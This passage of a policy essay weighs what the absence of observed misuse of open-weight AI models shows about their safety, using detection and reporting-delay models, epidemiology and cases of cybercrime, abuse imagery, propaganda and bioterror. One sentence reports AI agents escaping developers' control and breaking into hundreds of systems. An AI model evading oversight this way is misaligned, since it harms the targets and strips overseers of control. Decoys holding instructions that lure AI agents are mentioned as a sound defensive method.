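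Account records help only if the developer looks at them and publishes what it finds. Lee writes that Chinese developers do not report criminal use of their products, and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's questions about the hackers. The relevant difference is therefore whether a vigilant company can see the misuse, which may or may not be the case on an open-weight model's own hosted service. Closed services also miss a lot of misuse, as the Addis Ababa hacker's thousand sessions showed.

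### When publicity exaggerates

A security company is also more likely to publicize an attack by an autonomous agent, even a failed one, than the same attack by a person, because AI makes the story newsworthy and the company often has a product to sell. Unit 42's report, for example, recommends several Palo Alto Networks products, though this doesn't make its findings false. When a security company discovers such an attack, the probability of the last step in the chain, publication, may be close to 100%.

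Publicity can also make a case sound stronger than it is. Some media described the attack on Taiwan as fully autonomous. Kevin Surace, a security executive, objected in SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems* that people had chosen the targets, set the goals and assembled the system.

The OECD builds its database of AI incidents from press articles, and two of its entries leave out important details from the original reports. According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), the AI-driven attacks enabled the theft of data, but Unit 42 had found that the thefts came from the hacker's manual work. The summary in *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026) links the doubling of attacks to DeepSeek, but TeamT5 had said it could not always identify the model. Someone who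 counted database entries without reading the original reports would overstate what DeepSeek had done.

Unnoticed incidents make the count of misuse too low and mistaken reports make it too high, but these errors don't cancel out. A critic of open release can't defend an exaggerated case by arguing that others must have gone unnoticed. Each reported case needs checking, and the number of unnoticed cases needs a separate estimate.

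### Can a large harm stay hidden?

People would notice if hackers cut off a city's electricity, and many investigators would want to know how it happened, but they might not identify the model the hackers used. The attack on Taiwan shows that a government can notice and confirm an attack without anyone identifying the model. This weakens the argument, which supporters of open release could make, that a low detection probability matters only for small harms.

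Suppose that people are certain to notice a large attack, and that investigators suspect AI 30% of the time, identify the model in 30% of those cases, and publish 90% of their findings. The attack then has an 8% chance of becoming observed misuse of a particular model. By the formula, there could be up to 37 large attacks in a year with no observed misuse.

But the formula ignores the total number of large attacks, which is known in this case. If hackers of any kind caused two city-wide blackouts last year, open-weight models can't have helped cause more than two. If hackers caused none, the models helped cause none, even if investigators are bad at identifying models. Knowing that no disaster of a visible type happened from any cause is therefore much better evidence than knowing that none was traced to AI.

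This argument is weak when a harm is already common. Suppose criminals carry out about 1,000 serious ransomware attacks in an ordinary year, and an open-weight model adds 50. Every victim notices, but the total rises by only 5%, which could easily be ordinary variation. To find the increase, investigators would have to identify the model's use in individual cases.

Spying is another exception, because a successful spy avoids causing visible harm. Lee cites Taiwan's National Security Bureau, which counted 2.63 million attempted intrusions a day against government networks in 2025. It is difficult to find the attempts that involved AI among so many, and a successful intrusion may look like an employee's ordinary work. A country could lose many secrets this way without any event the public would recognise as a disaster.

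### What would raise the detection probability

Incident databases include only cases that someone has already found, but better databases would make those cases easier to compare. An entry could separate what investigators observed from what they inferred, and state whether the model ran locally or through a service. It could also record how the case was discovered, which researchers would need to estimate the number of unnoticed cases by capture–recapture.

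Reporting duties could increase the share of known cases that become public. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act exempts many free and open-source models from other duties, but De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, explains that models with systemic risk are not exempt, so the Act can apply to the developer of a powerful open-weight model. But De Gregorio argues that monitoring after release does little once people can run the model independently, and developers can't report incidents they don't know about.

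California's 2025 law SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it has the same limitation for downloaded models. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) argues that Congress could set up an incident-reporting system, but he is responding to failures in AI companies' own tests. A system designed for those failures would miss most misuse of open-weight models unless it also required reports from victims, security companies or hosts.

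Companies that host open-weight models could keep logs and search them for abuse, as closed developers do. Such logs would have covered the hacker whom Unit 42 discovered, who relied on hosted services throughout. They would not record misuse by people who run models on their own hardware, and strict monitoring at some hosts might push criminals towards others. Logs would also contain legitimate users' private information.

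Investigators can also look for misuse before a victim complains, much as Sweden searched for the pig disease. Hunt.io noticed that the Hermes framework saves its output in folders with predictable names, and a search for such folders on the open internet returned 575 results. These give investigators places to look, but they can't all be counted as attacks, because Hermes is a popular tool with many legitimate uses.

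Decoy systems are another form of active search. A defender sets up a computer that looks valuable but has no real users, so almost any attempt to enter it is suspicious. The decoy can also contain instructions that a person would ignore but an AI agent might follow, which helps reveal agents. Decoys are good at catching attackers who scan widely, but they are likely to miss those who have chosen a particular target, such as a ministry or bank.

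Identifying the model remains the hardest step. A developer can add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output, but De Gregorio notes that users of an open-weight model can disable it. Investigators therefore depend mainly on settings and logs from the attacker's computer. If better forensic methods raised the chance of identifying the model from 30% to 60% in the invented break-in example, the detection probability would rise from 2.7% to 5.4%. A year with no observed misuse would then rule out totals above 56 break-ins, instead of totals above 111.

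Defenders could also measure the detection probability directly. Companies already hire testers to break into their systems, and some of these testers could use open-weight models without telling the staff who investigate. If investigators correctly named the model in four of 100 such tests, the first estimate for the steps up to identification would be 4%. Hired testers may be more or less careful than criminals, but this estimate would be based on measurement, while people on both sides now have to guess.

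## How long misuse can take to come to light

The detection probability is the chance that an incident ever becomes public, however long that takes. Even an incident that is certain to become public may take months or years to do so, and until then it looks the same as no incident. Delays matter most in the first months after a release, when few of the eventual reports have appeared.

### Two lags

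Before attackers can do serious harm with a newly released model, they need time to learn what it does well, connect it to tools that let it act, remove its refusals and choose targets. After they use it, more time passes before anyone publicly traces the harm to the model, and only this second lag is the reporting delay.

If attackers are still preparing, no harm has occurred yet, and defenders can use the time to repair software. If they have already attacked and nobody has reported it, harm has occurred and may be continuing.

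Preparation can take from weeks to years, as the cases of two religious groups that tried to use biological weapons show. According to Turner, Marinconz and Shimp (2025), in *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, the leaders of a commune in Oregon had the idea in late summer 1984 of making local voters ill, and members were poisoning restaurant food by early September. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo had a laboratory for making toxins by 1990, according to *Aum Shinrikyo*, an account of its weapons work, but did not spray anthrax over Tokyo until the middle of 1993. Aum was attempting something much harder than the Oregon group, which spread a common cause of food poisoning by hand.

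Nobody has measured how long hackers take to put a new model to serious use, but an earlier change in how criminals work gives some idea. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, the part of Google that helps companies after break-ins. Some criminals specialise in getting into networks and pass their access to others, such as ransomware gangs. In 2022 the median hand-off took more than eight hours. By 2025 it took 22 seconds, because the first group often installed the second group's tools in advance. Criminals took up to three years to make this change. A new model could likewise have little effect on misuse at first and a large effect later.

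### Effective exposure

Suppose that serious incidents begin as soon as a model is released and occur at a steady average of *λ* a year. Let *F*(*u*) be the share of incidents that become public within a time *u* of happening. After a quiet period of length *T*, an incident from the day of release has had the whole period to become public, so the chance that people know about it is *F*(*T*). An incident from yesterday has had only one day. Adding up these chances over the whole period gives the average number of incidents that should be public by now:

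*λ* × ∫₀ᵀ *F*(*u*) d*u*

The integral is the effective exposure, *E*. It replaces *T* in the rule of three, so the 95% upper bound becomes about 3/*E*. If every incident became public immediately, *F* would always be 1 and *E* would equal *T*. If some incidents never become public, *F* levels off below 1, at the detection probability. To isolate the effect of delay, assume that every incident eventually becomes public.

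A simple model of delay is the exponential distribution, in which an unreported incident has the same chance of coming to light on each further day. If the mean delay is *m*, then *F*(*u*) = 1 − e^(−*u*/*m*), and the effective exposure is:

*E* = *T* − *m*(1 − e^(−*T*/*m*))

If three months pass without a report and the mean delay is twelve months, *E* is 3 − 12 × (1 − e^(−0.25)), or about 0.35 months. Those three months provide as much evidence as ten or eleven days would if incidents came to light immediately. The upper bound rises from 12 incidents a year to about 104.

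The delay also weakens the earlier comparison of a dangerous model with a safe one. Without it, three months with no observed misuse would lower the probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to 38%. With a mean delay of twelve months, the probability would fall only to 49%.

Evidence accumulates faster the longer no misuse is observed. While *T* is much shorter than *m*, the effective exposure is roughly *T*²/(2*m*), so doubling the quiet period nearly quadruples it. In this example, six months without observed misuse count as 1.3 months, and the bound falls to 28 a year. Once *T* is much longer than *m*, the effective exposure is close to *T* − *m*, so five years count as about four. Waiting long enough therefore overcomes a reporting delay, but a low detection probability weakens the evidence by the same factor however long people wait.

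Preparation time shortens the exposure further. If attackers need a month before they can use the model, only the last two of the three months could contain any incidents. The effective exposure drops to 0.16 months and the bound rises to about 228 a year. This bound limits the rate after attackers are ready, which is the rate that matters for the future. Applying it to all three months would give 57 attacks, which is too many because none could have happened in the first month.

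### How epidemiologists correct recent counts

Health officials face the same problem when they count cases in a current outbreak. Someone who fell ill yesterday may not have seen a doctor yet, or the laboratory may not have finished the test. The counts for the most recent days are therefore too low, and an epidemic can appear to be shrinking while it is still growing.

Nowcasting is the standard correction for reporting delays. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* explains it with a "reporting triangle", a table with a row for each day people fell ill and a column for each possible delay. Officials can fill in the whole row for a day long ago, but only the first cell for today, so the known numbers form a triangle, and nowcasting estimates the rest. If officials usually hear of 40% of cases within two days, and the records show 12 people who fell ill two days ago, the likely total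 for that day is 12/0.4, or 30.

This division doesn't help when there are no reports, because zero divided by 0.4 is still zero. Effective exposure, calculated from the same information about delays, shows how many incidents could have occurred without anyone reporting them yet.

Both calculations require a good estimate of the delay. *Nowcast-It*, which describes software for these corrections, notes that typical delays run from days for influenza and Ebola to months for tuberculosis and years for AIDS. Officials know these delays from many past cases in which both the illness and the report were dated. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* advises analysts to allow for a long enough maximum delay, based on knowledge of the reporting system, especially early in an outbreak. There are few past cases of serious misuse of open-weight models, and investigators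 often don't know when the attack began.

Using only recent cases makes the delay look too short. Suppose a model has been public for three months, and an analyst estimates the delay from minor cases of misuse already reported. None of these cases can have taken more than three months to come to light. If the true mean delay is twelve months, the reported cases will have an average delay of about 29 days. An analyst who used that average would put the upper bound on serious incidents at about 17 a year instead of 104.

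Statisticians can allow for this cut-off in principle, but three months of data contain very little information about long delays. If the true mean delay were five years instead of one, the average delay among the reported cases would be only about a day longer, but the correct upper bound would be 488 a year instead of 104. No realistic number of cases would let an analyst tell these two situations apart, so the analyst would have to choose between them by guessing how investigators and attackers behave.

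Delays can also change over time. *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* found that ignoring such changes could severely bias the estimated number of new cases. With AI misuse, a well-publicised attack might shorten the delay by prompting investigators to check whether models were used in their other cases, while attackers who learned to hide their agents would lengthen it.

### Three years without a case of polio

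Polio can keep spreading during a period with no reported cases, because most people who catch it have no symptoms. According to *Modeling undetected live poliovirus circulation after apparent interruption of transmission* (2015), type 1 poliovirus paralyses about one in 200 infected people who have no immunity. As vaccination reduces infections, the gaps between cases of paralysis grow longer, and it becomes harder to tell whether the virus has gone.

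Eichner and Dietz (1996) used computer simulations in *Eradication of Poliomyelitis* to work out how long officials should wait. They modelled a population of 200,000 people in which chance decided who infected whom. Vallejo, Pearson and colleagues (2019) describe the procedure in *Evaluating the probability of silent circulation of polio in small populations*. Each simulation began with a paralysed patient and ran for ten years. Eichner and Dietz then estimated the chance of silent infection after a given time without a new paralysis case. They did this by calculating the share of simulated case-free periods of that length in which the virus was still spreading.

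Eichner and Dietz found that after two years without a paralysed patient, the chance that the virus was still spreading could be as high as 38%. Being 95% sure that it had gone took more than three years without a case. After five years, the chance that it was still spreading was between 0.1% and 1%.

Vallejo and colleagues varied the assumptions in populations of 5,000 to 25,000 and found that starting each simulation with a patient tended to overstate the chance of silent infection after a long gap, while stopping after ten years understated it. A larger problem is that the original model assumed officials would hear of every paralysed patient, as Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*.

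Nigeria later provided a real test. From August 2014 to June 2016, nobody there found type 1 wild polio in a patient or a sewage sample. During this period, Famulare (2015), in *Has Wild Poliovirus Been Eliminated from Nigeria?*, used data up to March 2015 to estimate the chance that the virus was gone. Nightingale and colleagues give his estimate as 84%. He also estimated that, if the virus was still there, officials had a more than 99% chance of finding a case by the end of 2015.

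Officials found none in 2015, but in July 2016 the virus reappeared in the north-eastern state of Borno. Genetic evidence weakly linked it to a virus last seen in the region in 2013, so it had probably been spreading there undetected rather than arriving from abroad. The 84% estimate may have been reasonable, since events with a 16% chance do happen, but the 99% forecast is harder to defend. Armed conflict had kept health workers out of parts of Borno, while the national figures for reporting paralysis looked excellent.

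Using a model that allows for differences in surveillance between districts, Nightingale and colleagues estimate that in any month from 2014 to 2016, Nigeria had only a 5–9% chance of detecting the virus if it persisted at a very low level in a single district. For the 23 quiet months, their model gives an 85% chance that the virus had gone, close to Famulare's figure. For August 2020, when officials certified Nigeria free of wild polio, it gives 98%. However, the researchers already knew the outcome when they chose their assumptions, and a less strict definition of "gone" would have produced high confidence that the virus had gone by mid-2015, when it was still spreading.

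Officials can shorten the wait by searching for poliovirus directly. In 2013, Israel found it in sewage although no patients had shown symptoms. Nigeria expanded its sewage sampling after 2016, and by 2020 the sampling alone would have supported 91% confidence that the virus was gone.

Polio can spread unnoticed because it paralyses only one in 200 of the people it infects. Misuse of a model can go unnoticed in a similar way if a criminal group uses it for many quiet break-ins and only rarely causes visible damage. Polio needs an unbroken chain of infections to survive, so a country that sees no cases for long enough can eventually be confident that it has gone for good. A long period without misuse does not rule out later misuse of an open-weight model, because published weights remain available even if nobody uses them for years.

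### Two biological attacks recognised late

People in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, began to fall ill with severe food poisoning on 9 September 1984. Doctors identified the bacterium, a type of salmonella, within four days. The outbreak was hard to miss. In all, 751 people fell ill and at least 45 went to hospital, though nobody died. Török, Tauxe and colleagues note in *A Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination* that doctors had reported no salmonella in the area during the first eight months of the year.

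Health officials interviewed restaurant customers and staff, checked the city's water and traced food back to its suppliers. Most patients had eaten from salad bars, but the contaminated food differed between restaurants, and officials found no supplier common to all of them. Guests at 20 banquets in two of the restaurants did not fall ill, although their food came from the same kitchens. Investigators nevertheless concluded in November 1984 that poor food handling was to blame.

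Congressman James Weaver argued in February 1985 that members of the nearby Rajneeshee commune had poisoned the food to influence a county election. Many people called him paranoid and prejudiced, according to Turner and colleagues, but he was right. After the commune collapsed that year, members confessed to the poisoning, and in October the FBI seized a salmonella sample from the commune's medical centre that matched the bacterium from the outbreak. Officials had noticed the illness within about a week, but took almost 13 months to find the evidence that confirmed its cause.

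The Tokyo attack took longer to come to light because it failed. At the end of June 1993, people in the district of Kameido complained of a foul smell from Aum Shinrikyo's headquarters. On 1 July, neighbours saw mist coming from the roof, and the local environmental office received 118 complaints that day. Officials took air samples, photographed the spraying, and collected and refrigerated some of the dark fluid that ran down the building. Aum moved out, and people largely forgot the incident.

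*Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) traces how the attack came to light. Police discovered Aum's work on biological weapons after the group released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The public learned in May 1996, at a court hearing for the group's founder, that the 1993 mist had been an attempt to start an anthrax epidemic. Laboratory tests on the stored fluid began only in November 1999, more than six years after the attack. They found a harmless strain of anthrax that Japanese vets used as a vaccine.

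In 1999, researchers also telephoned 39 medical practices in the area, and no doctor recalled a patient with anthrax or an unexplained illness like it. Apparently, then, no biological attack had made anyone in Tokyo ill with anthrax by 1994, but it would have been wrong to conclude that no group was trying. Aum killed people with a different weapon in 1995.

In both cases, people had the physical evidence early but didn't know what it meant until investigators pursued the group for other reasons. If the commune had held together, or if Aum had stopped after 1993, the attacks might have gone unrecognised for much longer. We know the delays only for attacks that somebody eventually recognised, so they probably understate how long such attacks can stay hidden.

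### How long intruders go unnoticed

Computer security has better data, because investigators can often work out when an intruder first entered a network. Kutscher reports that in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median dwell time, from entry to discovery, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to intruders who stayed hidden for long periods, often in edge devices, such as routers, that standard security software doesn't monitor.

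Spies typically go undetected for much longer than criminals, a difference the overall median doesn't show. The median dwell time was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who typically get remote jobs at foreign companies under false names. In one espionage campaign, which used a program called BRICKSTORM to keep access to network devices, the average was 393 days. Mandiant found that many companies delete their activity logs after 90 days, so by the time they found BRICKSTORM they often could not tell how the intruders had got in.

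These figures leave out all undiscovered thefts and spying operations. When Google published a tool for finding BRICKSTORM, Mandiant's technology chief, Charles Carmakal, told reporters that many organisations would find intruders they had not known about, some of whom might already have left (quoted in CyberScoop). The figures also cover only cases Mandiant investigated. Intrusions at companies that never called an investigator could have gone unnoticed for longer or shorter periods.

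Dwell time also understates how long a model's misuse can stay hidden, because it ends when someone discovers the intruder. Tracing the attack to a model may take months more, or never happen.

Kutscher reports that after more than 500,000 hours of investigations, Mandiant did not think AI had directly caused the breaches of 2025, and still blamed most successful intrusions on basic human and technical failures. This is some reassurance about ordinary crime, because investigators discover most of the criminals they will ever find fairly quickly. It is less informative about espionage, where the median time to detection was 122 days. A spy who broke in after August therefore had at least an even chance of being undetected at the end of the year.

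### Harms that show within hours

Supporters of open release can fairly reply that some harms would not stay hidden for months. A ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a 2025 case in which a criminal group began working inside a network about 70 minutes after the first infection and went on to destroy the victim's backups and lock its computers. If hackers shut down a city's electricity, residents would notice within minutes.

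The reply is correct, so analysts have to set the delay separately for each harm. The table gives the 95% upper bound on incidents per year after quiet periods of different lengths. It assumes exponential delays, with the means for the two middle rows calculated from Mandiant's medians, and counts only the time until discovery.

| Harm | Mean delay | After 1 quiet month | After 3 months | After 1 year |
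|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass outage | almost none | 36 | 12 | 3 |
| Typical network intrusion | 20 days | 74 | 15 | 3.2 |
| Espionage | 176 days | 441 | 55 | 5.2 |
| Espionage like the BRICKSTORM campaign | 393 days | 954 | 111 | 8.6 |

The delay in discovering espionage greatly limits what anyone can conclude about it a month after a release, but it matters much less after a year, provided that someone will eventually discover the spies.

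The first row applies only to the number of outages from all causes. Anyone counting the outages that a particular model helped cause must also allow for the time investigators need to identify the model.

A harm that people notice at once may also take a long time to prepare. People noticed the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway immediately, but it came about five years after Aum set up its first toxin laboratory. No mass poisoning occurred in Tokyo during those years, but that did not show how close the group was to causing one.

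## What should have been seen by now, by type of harm

A period without observed misuse is good evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would probably have caused visible harm in that time. A few months is long enough to expect that for some types of harm, but even several lifetimes would be too short for others.

To find out which harms should have been seen by now, an analyst has to estimate how often each harm happened before AI, how many cases a dangerous model would add, and what share of those cases people would notice and trace to the model. These estimates give the likelihood ratio, and a lower ratio is stronger evidence of safety. The table applies this test to four harms people have feared from open-weight models.

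| Harm | Before AI | Predicted effect of a dangerous model | Observed so far | Likelihood ratio if nothing is observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual imagery of children and of people who did not consent | Fakes took skill and time | Rapid growth | Thousands of items a year | None, because there is no quiet |
| Cybercrime | Constant attempts | 10 extra traceable incidents a year | Several cases, though the role of published weights is unclear | 0.05 after a year |
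| Influence operations | Common | Opinion shifts by one percentage point | Frequent use, but little measurement of effects | 0.98 after two ordinary polls |
| Epidemic that people cause, with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% a year | 1.5% a year | None traced to AI | 0.988 after a year |

The predictions for cybercrime and influence operations are invented, because critics have seldom given numbers. Those for epidemics come from a survey of experts.

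### Sexual imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, began monitoring AI-generated material in early 2023. In reports from 2023 and 2024, it warned that this material would become more common, more realistic and more extreme.

The warnings about AI-generated child sexual abuse material were right. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. They identified 3,443 videos, up from 13 in 2024, and put 65% of them in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of criminal videos made without AI. The foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* reports that analysts found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all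 of 2025.

The 265-fold rise in videos probably overstates the growth in offending. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that the count depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports to them. Reports containing realistic AI material rose much less, from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The two figures are compatible because one report can lead to many videos.

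Other problems make the counts too low. Offenders can keep material on their own devices or share it through encrypted networks, where analysts can't see it. Some AI images are so realistic that analysts recognise them as synthetic only because they know the child and know the event never happened. If they don't know the child, they may record the image as a photograph.

Children also report faked sexual images of themselves. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives figures from a service that helps British children get sexual images of themselves taken down. In the first half of 2026, the service received 420 reports of images that the children believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these images may not have involved AI.

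The foundation calls open-source models, its term for models that people can download and modify, the "tool of choice" for offenders who make this material. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 customised models, some imitating real children. They have also seen offenders warn each other against cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because a company could keep records and identify them. Some forums ban members who use such services.

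These bans support Saxe's argument that record-keeping deters criminals from using closed models. The hacker in Addis Ababa ignored the risk of being recorded, but a community of offenders has organised to avoid it. Open weights are therefore a large part of this problem, although some offenders would have found other tools without them. In South Korea in 2024, thousands of sexual deepfakes circulated on Telegram, with victims at more than 200 schools and universities and in the military. Over 80% of the people arrested were teenagers, who probably needed little skill.

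This type of misuse has been observed, but a period with no observed misuse of one particular model could still be informative. Suppose offenders made 1% of the videos found in 2025, or about 34, with a new video model. Files sometimes contain data that identifies the model, though offenders can remove this data. If analysts could identify the model in one video in ten, the chance that they would miss it in all 34 would be only about 3%. A year without an identified video would then be good evidence that offenders weren't using the model even on this small scale.

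The foundation's figures also suggest how quickly a harm can appear. Open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025, and the count of abuse videos rose from 13 to thousands that year. Many people wanted to make this material, the new tools made it easy, and each video was evidence of the crime. Harms that are harder to commit or easier to hide can take much longer to show up.

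### Cybercrime

Cybercrime is the harm for which a period without observed misuse could be most informative, because so many people are already attempting it. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million attempted intrusions a day in 2025 against the island's critical infrastructure, including hospitals, banks, energy companies and government agencies. A model that greatly improved attackers' chances should lead to more successful intrusions fairly soon.

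Suppose a dangerous model would add 10 serious incidents a year that are traceable to it in principle, and that 30% of them would become public. We would then expect to hear of three a year, and the chance of hearing of none would be e^(−3), or about 0.05. A year with no publicly reported incidents would therefore lower the probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to about 5%.

This result depends on the expected number of visible incidents, which is the number of extra incidents multiplied by the share that becomes public. Whenever that expected number is three, the ratio is about 0.05. The table uses the lower detection probabilities from the earlier invented example of break-ins, where 2.7% became public through victims and 7.6% once investigators also found some attackers' files.

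| Extra incidents a year | Share that becomes public | Visible incidents expected | Ratio after a quiet year | A 50% belief in danger falls to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 3 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 10 | 7.6% | 0.76 | 0.47 | 32% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 0.27 | 0.76 | 43% |
| 100 | 2.7% | 2.7 | 0.07 | 6% |

Even if only 2.7% of incidents are detected, 100 extra incidents should produce two or three known cases. A critic who predicts 100 therefore can't explain a year with no observed misuse by saying that most incidents stay hidden. That explanation works for a critic who predicts 10, if the detection probability is really that low. Defending the strong conclusion in the top row requires showing that people would trace about a third of serious incidents to the right model. That is hard to believe, because investigators often could not name the model in the cases from the summer of 2026.

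Those cases also mean that open-weight models as a group have not had a quiet year. One or two cases don't settle the matter, however, because even a fairly safe model may occasionally play a part in a crime. Suppose a safe model would contribute to one serious incident a year and a dangerous one to 11, and 30% become public. People would hear of an average of 0.3 incidents a year with the safe model and 3.3 with the dangerous one. If *k* incidents become public in a year, the likelihood ratio is:

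(3.3/0.3)^*k* × e^(−(3.3 − 0.3)) = 11^*k* × 0.05

With no incidents, the ratio is 0.05, as before. With one incident, it is about 0.55, so the year's record is still slight evidence that the model is safe. With two, it is 6, and someone who thought the model was 50% likely to be dangerous should now think it is 86% likely. People who disagree about a model should therefore agree in advance on what counts as an incident, because a single doubtful case can reverse the conclusion.

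The DeepSeek cases could yield a count of zero or several, depending on what analysts agree to include. An analyst who counts only harm from published weights would leave out Unit 42's hacker, who used DeepSeek's hosted service, and might or might not include TeamT5's cases. The hackers might also have done as much damage with another tool, in which case none of the harm was additional.

Some AI incidents should not be in the count under any definition. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that AI agents escaped the control of four developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta) in 2026 and broke into hundreds of company and government systems. These were failures of control at AI companies, not misuse of a downloaded model. They still suggest that capable agents can get into many networks, which is worrying if criminals have agents of similar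 ability.

### Influence operations

Governments and political groups ran propaganda campaigns long before language models existed, and people now regularly use AI for them. OpenAI's reports on Russian and Iranian campaigns describe some of this use, and *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) mentions AI-generated propaganda from groups ranging from jihadists to neo-Nazis. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the think tank CSIS, predicts that propaganda and recruitment will be among terrorists' main uses of AI, and that the overall effect of AI on terrorism will probably be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

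So open-weight models have been used this way, but people dispute whether the propaganda changes anything. If Lambert is right that producing text was never the main obstacle, large numbers of AI-written articles might have little effect. The absence of a visible effect is only weak evidence for his view, because ordinary measurements would rarely reveal one.

Suppose a campaign raises support for a policy from 50% to 51%, and pollsters question 1,000 people before the campaign and another 1,000 afterwards. Because the two samples differ by chance, the pollsters would usually treat a change as significant only if it exceeded about 4.4 percentage points. They would find no significant change about 93% of the time with the campaign, compared with 95% of the time without it. The ratio of these two probabilities is 0.98, so the lack of a significant change is hardly evidence against the campaign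 having worked.

A statistically significant change in opinion would not prove much either, because it would be only about 1.5 times as likely with the campaign as without it, and hundreds of other events might explain it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point shift, the pollsters would need to question about 39,000 people each time. Even polls that large would not show whether the campaign caused the shift or which model wrote the articles.

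A one-point shift in opinion can decide a close election. Supporters of open release can fairly say that nobody has demonstrated such a shift, but they can't use ordinary polls to show that none occurred. But if open-weight models had moved opinion by 20 points within a year, two polls of 1,000 people would almost certainly have detected the change, although the pollsters would still have had to work out the cause.

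Analysts could learn more by measuring the steps before persuasion, such as how many real people read the material and how many pass it on, because an operation that reaches almost nobody can't have changed many minds. These measurements would test Lambert's explanation more directly than waiting for a surprising election result.

### Biological attack

Attempts at biological attack are rare, and neither the Oregon poisoning nor Aum's anthrax spray caused an epidemic. With so few cases, history alone gives only a rough idea of the risk, and researchers have asked experts to estimate it.

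In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimated a baseline risk of 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several specified abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

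A fivefold increase in the risk of such an epidemic would be extremely serious, but a single year without one would be very little evidence against it. The chance of a quiet year would fall only from 99.7% to 98.5%. The ratio of the second figure to the first is 0.988, so a quiet year would lower a 50% belief in the higher risk to 49.7%. It would take about 250 quiet years to bring the combined ratio down to 0.05.

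The absence of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths is weak evidence mainly because such an epidemic is unlikely under both views, so better detection would not strengthen the evidence much. Nobody would miss an epidemic that large, though scientists might disagree about whether people had caused it. If they recognised the human cause only half the time, the likelihood ratio would rise from 0.988 to 0.994.

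The higher estimate also applies only if models have the specified abilities, so a quiet year is even weak evidence against it only if models had those abilities during that year. The experts were estimating the effect of language models in general, so what a quiet year shows about open-weight models also depends on how much of the extra risk those models cause.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar result for lone attackers. Its model combines historical cases, expert opinion and rates of comparable events. It assumes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding an average of about 12,000 deaths a year.

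If that estimate is right, the average epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people, but the likelihood ratio for a year without one would be 0.991. Greenblatt's estimate of about 100,000 extra deaths a year is about eight times higher. A measure that costs $200 billion a year might be worthwhile under Greenblatt's estimate but wasteful under the lower one. Yet several decades without an epidemic would provide almost no evidence about which estimate is closer to the truth.

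Experts also disagreed before the latest models appeared. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* compares forecasts from a 2022 tournament. The median specialist in biological risk gave a 1% chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen. Among "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, the median was 0.01%. The years since could not have settled this disagreement, because both groups expected no extinction in that time.

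The absence of smaller events could be more informative. If there were 100 serious attempts for every epidemic, most of which failed before anyone fell ill, the 1.2-point increase in the experts' estimate would mean 1.2 extra attempts a year. If police discovered and publicised half of these, the likelihood ratio for a year without a publicised attempt would be about 0.55, which would reduce a 50% belief in the higher risk to 35%.

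The figure of 100 attempts is invented, and an attack that needs only one competent person might come with far less warning. Intelligence services may also keep foiled plots secret. Even so, to know whether the risk is growing, a government should count suspicious orders of genetic material and failed attempts rather than wait for epidemics.

### Trials with people in a laboratory

Researchers can also test whether AI helps unskilled people do the laboratory work, without waiting for an attacker to try. In these studies, called uplift trials, they give some participants a language model and others ordinary sources of information, then compare the results.

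*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest randomised trial of novices doing complex biology in a physical laboratory. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was the completion of three linked tasks that imitate reverse genetics, a way of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Access to language models did not increase the share of participants who completed all three.

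That is evidence against the fear that models available in mid-2025 could quickly enable a beginner to make a virus. But few people in either group finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If each group had 100 people and 5% could finish without AI, a standard statistical test would find no significant difference about three times in four if the models doubled that share to 10%, and about a third of the time if they tripled it to 15%.

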